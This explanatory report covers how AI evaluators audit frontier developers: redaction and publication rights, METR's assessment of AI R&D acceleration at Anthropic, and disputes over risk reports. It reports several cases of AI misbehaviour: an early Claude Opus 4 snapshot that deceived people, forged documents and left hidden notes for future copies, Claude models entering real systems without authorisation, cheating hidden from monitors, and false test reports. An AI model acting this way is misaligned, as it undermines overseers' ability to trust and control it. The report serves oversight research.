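All these regimes except accident investigation measure the audited party against criteria that somebody else wrote. Accountants, for example, have rules for when a company may record a sale. There is no comparable rule for what counts as a false test report, how many a coding agent may make, or how clear an instruction must be before the agent's developer is responsible for the result. Auditors can't apply the table of opinions in ISA 705 until somebody has settled what would count as a misstatement.

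Financial auditors sometimes also lack agreed criteria for judging the other material in an annual report, such as a chairman's letter, so they rely on discussion and judgement. Under the PCAOB's AS 2710, an auditor who suspects a material misstatement of fact there should consider that there may be "no standards by which to assess its presentation" and that the two sides may have valid differences of opinion. The auditor should discuss the matter with the client and, if still concerned, suggest that the client consult someone else, such as its lawyer. An auditor who concludes that a misstatement remains must tell the client and the client's audit committee in writing.

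In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote that AI audits need criteria, and that without consensus standards an audit may have to weigh many factors at once. NTIA therefore considered it critical that auditors disclose their scope and methods, so that readers can compare audits.

One partial solution is to use the developer's own claims as the criteria. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check companies against their stated safety policies as well as regulations and industry best practices. If a developer says its agent reports accurately on its testing, an auditor can count 12 false reports against that claim. But an auditor that relied only on such claims would find the most fault with the developers that made the most specific ones, and a developer could protect itself by promising very little.

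The coding agent's developer also faces none of the deadlines and penalties that apply to a listed company. A listed American company has to file audited accounts, and the SEC won't normally accept them with an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, so an auditor who refuses to give a better opinion can seriously harm the company. The coding agent's developer can release its product with a disclaimer from the evaluator, or with no audit at all, unless its customers or a regulator object.

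Accounts describe a period that has ended, while an AI system may change before the report comes out. AS 2801 is still useful here because it distinguishes two kinds of information that arrive after the end of the year. If the information concerns conditions that already existed, such as the bankruptcy of a customer who had long been in trouble, the company changes its accounts. If it concerns a later event, such as a fire, the accounts stay the same, though the company may have to disclose the event. By the same logic, newly found training records that explain the 12 false reports should change the evaluator's finding. If the developer installs a patch after the evaluation, the report should keep the finding about the tested version and describe the patch next to it, noting whether anyone has tested the patch.

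## Who decides what an AI evaluator may publish, and how should a redacted report be read?

Law and professional standards, which the client didn't write, give accountants the right to publish an adverse opinion. An AI evaluator that works with a developer's private information usually has only the rights in its contract. Brundage and colleagues note that developers typically negotiate these contracts case by case, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. If the coding agent's evaluator published a report that left out the training records, readers couldn't tell whether the evaluator had never seen them, had found nothing in them or had agreed not to mention them.

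### Standards, codes and the White House accord

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. AEF-1 hasn't become the accepted standard for evaluations inside developers, since OpenAI said a year later that embedded evaluations still had no standards.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also commit to giving evaluators "appropriate" access, which the Code describes only in general terms. Developers send the evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office with their own, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, but don't have to endorse the evaluators' reports. The AI Office may therefore see both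 sides of a disagreement, but the Code has no procedure for resolving it.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed more detailed rules. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people who moved between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. In a dispute, the company could correct only factual errors. If a report contained secrets, the public would get a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full text. A new body, modelled on the American regulator of company auditors, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

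The same proposals grade audits by four levels of assurance. At the first level, described in the paper as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out that the company had deceived them about something significant only at the fourth level, which isn't yet feasible. So when an evaluator reports a clean finding today, the developer may have misled them, whatever the contract says about publication.

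The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, makes independent evaluation one of four safety measures. Trump has called the one-page accord "morally binding", but according to Reuters it contains nothing about how the reviews should work. On December 3 the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so an auditor may start work before they exist. Under the accord's text, a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor that needs the company's permission to publish anything.

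### The talks over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. In October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

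The companies said they worried that embedded evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew of past dealings, told Reuters that what a developer considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the training records in the coding agent dispute would show whether the developer had rewarded false reports, but they would also show competitors how the developer trains its models.

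Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

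Neither reply contradicts the account. Anthropic didn't rule out that the description fitted some of its discussions, and it confirmed that new evaluators need approval. OpenAI ruled out control over the full text but not over parts of it. Both companies also described their position at the time they replied, while the most serious allegation was about the position on October 5. The unnamed sources may have had their own reasons to pressure the companies, but Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with.

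In a public letter in September, signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators set out their minimum conditions: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In mid-October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access, as Reuters reported.

### What the developers now allow

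Outside evaluators once depended largely on developers to report their work. In a response published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reported outside testers' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". The agreements of autumn 2026 let evaluators publish their findings themselves, but the terms differ a good deal.

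| | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions in public |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Evidence on whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out |
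| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests and selected models | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that redactions for METR's embedded team are limited to much the same areas that Anthropic keeps off limits to the team, such as customers' data. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. These terms are close to what METR proposed in October.

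The first tier has a weakness that could affect the findings themselves. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after its current review. SecureBio therefore knows that the company reading its draft will also decide whether to grant it better terms, much as a Gujarat auditor knew who would hire it next year. Anthropic has good reason to start cautiously with an organisation it doesn't know well, but readers should treat a clean first-tier report with more caution than one from METR, even if the two evaluators are equally skilled and honest.

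Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, has some good protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

Under a further clause, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. If an engineer at the coding agent's developer mentioned that training rewarded unverified reports of passing tests, an evaluator bound by this rule would have to find the reward in the training records or ask the developer to confirm it before publishing.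 The rule protects readers from office rumours, but asking for confirmation also gives the developer time to prepare an explanation and may reveal which engineer talked.

A declined attestation resembles management's refusal to sign a written representation in a financial audit, but it is weaker evidence. OpenAI might decline because the remark was true and damaging, because it was wrong, or because its lawyers dislike signing anything. Readers could learn more if Apollo reported how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI gave.

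The critics object mainly to limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and that in many cases it approves each member of the assessors' teams. In October, METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, who had recently left OpenAI, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them employee-level access. Thezvi adds that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

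These limits matter most when Apollo finds no problem, because readers will then want to know what it asked for and didn't get. If it finds that training did reward subversion, its lack of access to Slack hardly matters. Apollo has said that its reports will include the questions it couldn't assess.

### Four kinds of control

A developer with editorial control may be able to block a report, approve its wording, remove certain categories of information or delay publication. The earlier example of the independent auditor can show how much these differences matter. The auditor reports a fault in 90% of faulty systems and 10% of sound ones, and the reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is faulty.

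Suppose first that the developer has a veto and blocks every negative finding. A clean report still means what it did before, because the developer has no reason to interfere with it, so it lowers the probability of a fault to about 3%. If no report is published, readers who know that the audit took place can infer that the finding was negative, which raises the probability to 69%. But if only half of all developers commission audits, regardless of whether their systems are faulty, and outsiders don't know which ones do, a missing report raises it only to about 30%.

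A developer with a veto can also commission several audits and publish only the most favorable. With five audits whose errors are independent, about 41% of faulty systems and almost all sound ones would receive at least one clean report. A single published clean report would then lower the probability that a system is faulty only to about 9%. An evaluator with no right to publish its findings should therefore at least have the right to disclose that it carried out an audit.

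Letting the developer approve the text does more harm to the reliability of clean reports. Suppose the developer softens half of the negative findings until they read like clean ones. Among 1,000 systems, 110 faulty ones and 760 sound ones would then have clean-looking reports, so a system with such a report would have a 13% chance of a fault instead of 3%. Few reports would be withheld, because softened versions would replace them. Evaluators may also soften their wording from the start to avoid an argument, which would leave no deleted sentences to disclose.

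If the developer can redact only certain categories of information, the evaluator can still publish its conclusion but may have to leave out the evidence, and then other experts can't check the work. Suppose that if the evidence were public, they would expose half of the auditor's false alarms within a few weeks and never overturn a correct finding. The chance of a fault would then be 82% for a negative finding that survived their scrutiny, compared with 69% if the evidence were redacted.

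The effect of redactions depends largely on how broad the permitted categories are. Removing customers' data would hardly affect a report on the coding agent's honesty, but "confidential information" could include every training record. The evaluator also needs permission to mention redactions, because otherwise readers can't tell a removed finding from a subject on which the evaluator found nothing. CNA reported that the terms of one 2026 review barred the evaluators from independently disclosing redactions, and that the evaluators hadn't verified the developer's fixes.

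Delaying a report doesn't change its text and may have a good purpose, such as giving the developer time to fix a security hole before the report describes it. Readers can infer nothing about the findings from a 60-day wait that applies to every report, but a late report is a warning sign if the developer asks for delays only when the findings are unwelcome. Even a short delay can push publication of a finding past the model's release, and a delay with no final date lets the developer block publication indefinitely.

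### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest example of a redacted report so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If AI greatly speeds up the building of better AI, extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly.

METR's staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29. According to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they had test scores for unreleased models, historical data on training efficiency, figures on computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. They interviewed about 15 key employees on a broad range of subjects, excluding the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers met with them frequently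 and helped with the data and analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

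METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in computing power for training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR gave this figure, the most dramatic one, little weight because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

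The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AECI covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI may improve faster than elsewhere. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data. METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more data arrived and wasn't confident in that assessment.

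METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

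Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off, said he thought the company had made the right choice, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

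Both reasons are plausible, and readers can't tell from the redactions alone which mattered more, because a method that would speed up a competitor is also worth money to Anthropic. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement lends them some support, since he has seen the evidence, but it isn't clearly an admission against interest. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast, though regulators may not.

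According to thezvi, METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration, which makes it somewhat less likely that confirmation bias explains their finding.

### Reading the redaction statement

METR published a redaction statement with the assessment, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints the statement in German. Its main points, paraphrased here, show what to look for in other redaction statements.

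*Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the report.* Anything METR learned inside the company may therefore be missing. METR's embedded team now works under much narrower redaction categories. McCandlish described the assessment as separate from the embedded programme, so a reader shouldn't assume that the team's later reports will be as heavily redacted.

METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether the findings depended to any significant extent on what it removed. A reader should first check whether a report says the evaluator had this right. An evaluator that has it can be held to a statement that no redactions were important, but a reader can infer nothing from the silence of one that lacks it. METR had the right in its early 2026 assessment of four developers, and stated that no redacted information was important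 to its conclusions except where the report noted it. METR itself judged which information was important.

METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found especially informative. Readers therefore see METR's own conclusions, but only the supporting argument that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Thezvi takes METR to be implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public version. That may be right, but METR's statement also says the redacted evidence is hard to interpret, which is a reason for doubt.

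Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR attributes this reason to Anthropic and doesn't vouch for it. Readers can infer more from a redacted report when its evaluators can challenge redactions in public, as METR's embedded team can. If such a team quotes a developer's reason without objecting, it probably found the redactions at least tolerable.

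Some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what they protect, so even a report's account of what is missing is incomplete. Readers therefore can't tell how much the redactions weaken the report by counting them.

A table in the report lists important evidence that METR could or couldn't discuss, and every redaction that mattered to the conclusions is covered there or elsewhere in the report. Readers can best use the table by checking what public evidence remains for each conclusion. The AECI estimate still supports the doubled pace, but outsiders can't reproduce it because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Thezvi notes that the released models alone would fit a single jump with otherwise no change of pace. The conclusion about bottlenecks has less public support, and METR wasn't confident in it, so it deserves less weight than the doubling.

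Much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to fit it together. This is the reason to doubt that the hidden pages contain decisive proof, and it means another competent team might have read the same pages and reached a different estimate. METR's own team disagreed, and the headline figure is the view of most of its members.

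The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. For much of the report, a newspaper can accurately write "METR believes this after seeing the evidence", but "the evidence shows" would be an overstatement. METR's belief is still informative, because METR had 11 weeks of access that nobody else outside the company had, and it volunteered the weaknesses of its own report.

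A statement that a report contains no redactions can mislead, because the report may still rest on evidence readers can't see. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no specific redactions to comment on, yet some of its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. That evidence was never in the text, so it didn't need to be redacted. Readers should therefore ask separately whether the developer removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on non-public evidence.

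Suppose the coding agent's evaluator publishes its 200 transcripts but has to remove the training records. Readers can still check that the agent made 12 false reports, but they have to take the evaluator's word that training caused them. If the developer also had the instruction removed, even the 6% rate would be hard to interpret, because readers couldn't judge whether the wording was ambiguous. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share*, a Canadian government publication, says that readers need to know a test's purpose and the context of use it represents before they can interpret its results.

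Someone who doesn't compete with Anthropic could read METR's full report without giving Anthropic's rivals useful information. Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and large online platforms in the EU already have to send regulators the unredacted versions of their audits. A second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, could review the report sooner. It would only have to publish whether the removed evidence supports METR's estimate and how much its own estimate, based on the same report, differs.

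## Where have outside reviewers and frontier developers disagreed?

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating followed several disagreements between outside reviewers and frontier developers. In the disputes of 2025 and 2026 that became public, the two sides more often disagreed about why a model had acted as it did, whether the developer's case for the model's safety held up, or whether the model had crossed a line the developer itself had drawn, and seldom about what the model had done.

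### Corrections to the facts

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company came across them in August while assembling material to share with METR.

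Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works, but a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four before it widened the search.

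METR hadn't disputed the original count. Anthropic found the gap because it had to hand over records. The organisations whose systems Claude entered can check their own incidents, but outsiders can't repeat the search.

METR's review of Anthropic's first risk report led to another correction in 2025. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, for example by penalising the model for writing down bad intentions. A model under such pressure may keep its bad intentions but stop writing about them, which makes its reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked for details, and Anthropic then found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

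Anthropic's first answer was probably an honest mistake, since a company trying to mislead METR probably wouldn't have investigated further and reported the result. But its staff had been wrong about their own training process, so even a sincere developer's account needs checking against records. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes some of the corrected information, but METR couldn't publish the original answers.

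### Why an early Claude Opus 4 schemed

Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in May 2025. Its scenarios gave the model a goal that conflicted with what its developers or users wanted. The snapshot deceived people unusually often. It also tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for internal use.

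Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and didn't dispute the observation, saying its own tests of the snapshot had given similar results. It explained that the snapshot followed harmful system prompts too readily, including instructions to pursue a goal above all else. Anthropic said it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this and had largely fixed the problem in later training. As evidence, it reported that the final model's rate of deception in its own tests was similar to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other released models. Apollo had not repeated its tests on the final model when Anthropic released it.

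Apollo had advised against a snapshot that Anthropic didn't release to the public, so the release didn't contradict Apollo's advice. Neither side changed its position on that snapshot. The open questions were whether Anthropic had correctly identified the cause and whether the repair had worked.

Apollo could have answered both questions by testing the early and final versions with and without instructions that push the model towards a conflicting goal. A model that is merely too obedient should deceive people only when given such instructions, while a model with a broader tendency to deceive should sometimes do so without them. Anthropic's comparison of the two versions is better evidence for its claim that the fault was mostly gone than for its claim about the cause, because further training might have reduced either kind of deception.

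Anthropic's case is stronger because anyone with an account could test the released model, so a false claim about it would have been easy to expose. But the snapshot stayed private, so outsiders could test only one of the two versions being compared.

METR later examined the matter in its 2025 review. Anthropic let it talk to Apollo about the snapshot and gave it evidence about a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions. METR mostly agreed that the final Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. But it thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out that the model recognised its alignment tests. This is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's comparison of the two versions.

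In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the 2026 cybersecurity incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes a critic as saying that the company later walked this back, and reports that Dario Amodei conceded it could have handled the matter better.

Anthropic's testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. This misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems. It does not show whether Claude noticed that they were real and carried on, which would have to be checked in the transcripts.

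### METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments

Anthropic's risk reports are arguments, so a reviewer can accept the conclusion and still reject the reasoning. METR did this to varying degrees in four reviews over twelve months. Three considered whether misaligned models might cause or contribute to a catastrophe, and the May review considered whether models might automate research and development (R&D).

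| Review | What METR used besides the risk report | View of the conclusion | View of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Internal documents, written answers, interviews | Agreed that risk was low | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Other materials from Anthropic, experience since release | Agreed that risk was very low | Several weak claims |
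| May 2026, automated R&D | Non-public materials, METR's own tests, experience since release | Agreed that risk was very low | Inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment in high-stakes settings | Nothing | Agreed that risk was low | Questioned the method |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Their three main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two.

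METR's main objection was to Anthropic's argument about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a deceptive Opus 4 would have had to work out how to hide its motives without writing any of that reasoning down, which it seemed unable to do. METR replied that hiding a motive might not require reasoning, because the model could be disposed not to write about it, either by instinct or because training had rewarded silence. The corrected answer about pressure on the chain of thought made this more plausible.

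A similar problem affected Anthropic's evidence about cheating. Opus 4 had sometimes cheated on tasks during training, and Anthropic had trained against the cheating it caught. That could have taught the model either to be honest or to hide its cheating better. Anthropic pointed out that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had declined at the same rate as cheating in its code, and expected that a model learning to hide would have dropped the mentions faster. METR saw no reason to expect that. Unless someone can say how fast the mentions would decline in a model learning to hide, the matching decline is about equally likely under either explanation, so Anthropic can't use it to rule out hiding.

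METR also had to take a good deal on trust. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that no training had secretly reduced the model's dangerous abilities and that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose. The answers were much like the written representations a company's management gives its financial auditor. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't read them. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five knowledgeable employees would have spotted a false answer, one interview had a 20% chance of exposing it, while ten would have had an 89% chance. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

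An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR found no issue serious enough to make it reject the report's conclusion. Readers can compare the remaining objections with the published report, but they can't see the weaker draft that METR first received. A short list of objections may therefore mean that the developer revised its report in response to the reviewer, and is little evidence of how good its original argument was.

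In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how much misbehaviour Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect. METR thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. How strong this evidence is depends on how likely a dangerous model was to cause a visible incident by then. A reader who starts with a 5% suspicion that the model is dangerous, and thinks 70% of dangerous models would have caused no visible incident in that time, would lower the suspicion only to about 3.6%. The evidence also came too late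 to help Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

METR came closest to rejecting a conclusion in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed very little, because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. METR had found in its own research that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR objected that AI could create danger by greatly speeding up AI research, long before it automated that research completely.

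METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, its own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR could therefore find against Anthropic's argument and still agree about the risk, so a headline that gave only one of these findings would mislead.

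Anthropic agreed to revise the text and did so. METR published a second review of the changes it expected. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still held that the argument didn't adequately support the conclusion. Tests from outside the report did most to settle the question of risk. Readers can check METR's public test results, but the survey's flaws are harder to judge without the individual answers.

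The October 2026 review is the weakest of the four as evidence of safety. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check of the draft. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

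A reviewer that reads only the developer's report can find gaps in the argument, but not facts the developer left out or got wrong. In 2025, METR learned about the pressure on the chain of thought by asking for more information. The August 2026 report therefore got a less thorough review than the 2025 report, although it covered much more capable models.

Anthropic may have taken earlier criticism into account. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an evaluation of the company's automated monitoring, which METR had recommended in 2025, and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic may have had other reasons for adding both.

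### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

Before the August report, Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research. It now has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the company's progress, which is the possibility METR had said in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the policy that took effect in July:

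- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Crossing the threshold is meant to be an early warning. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans, by that point, to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) In August, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold.

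METR disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026. It accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by that date. Unlike the October reviewers, this team had extensive non-public data, because it was also conducting the separate assessment of Anthropic's acceleration.

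"We don't believe we have crossed it" and "it is plausible that they crossed it" are compatible, since two people who both put the probability at 40% could say them. METR estimated that capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which gives a rough idea of how close the question is. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is about 37% with the curve centred on the estimate, or 56% with it centred on the middle of the interval. These figures cover the whole period up to October, so they don't directly show what was true in July.

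More data would narrow the interval, but the definition would still be open to dispute. AI may already have been helping with the research during METR's comparison period, and an earlier, slower baseline would make the recent speed-up larger. But the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate, so Anthropic could choose a faster stretch of earlier progress and get a smaller ratio. The policy also refers to "overall" capabilities, whereas the index covers tasks that are easy to score. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing in advance which index it will use, which dates form the baseline and what value counts as crossing the threshold.

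The two sides also seem to differ on what to do when it is uncertain whether a threshold has been crossed. Under the earlier rule for comparing mistakes, someone who puts the chance of crossing at 40% should take precautions if taking them needlessly would do less than two-thirds as much harm as taking them too late. Better security and monitoring cost money and slow down research, but they seem unlikely to do as much harm as a stolen or uncontrolled model. That favours treating "plausibly crossed" as crossed, at least for those precautions, though it doesn't show that the threshold had been crossed.

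Anthropic's position shifted in the autumn. In the same week as METR's review, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The shift may reflect faster research since August more than a concession to METR. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to mention anything that might soon happen. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

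Days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model didn't trigger the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected that Anthropic couldn't be confident of this after METR's findings. METR's speed-up estimate was for a stronger internal model, which Anthropic could point out in reply, but thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in capability. In any case, the first condition measures the pace of the company's progress, so releasing a weaker model wouldn't keep Anthropic below the threshold if it used a stronger one for its own research.

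No test has settled the disagreement. Readers can compare the policy's wording with METR's published estimate, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind that estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the assessment "is missing too much", and Cotra also called for far more concrete evidence. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands against the threshold. It will be most useful if it gives the baseline and the calculation as well as a verdict.

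### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Disagreements about method are easier to resolve before a developer has announced its conclusion. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. OpenAI therefore retrained the larger model itself, trying to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even this version didn't reach the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety policy.

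Repeating that work would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method. According to its gpt-oss model card, it showed METR, SecureBio and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo a draft paper and non-public training details. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. For example, it clarified what resources it assumed an attacker would have and improved some of its hacking tests.

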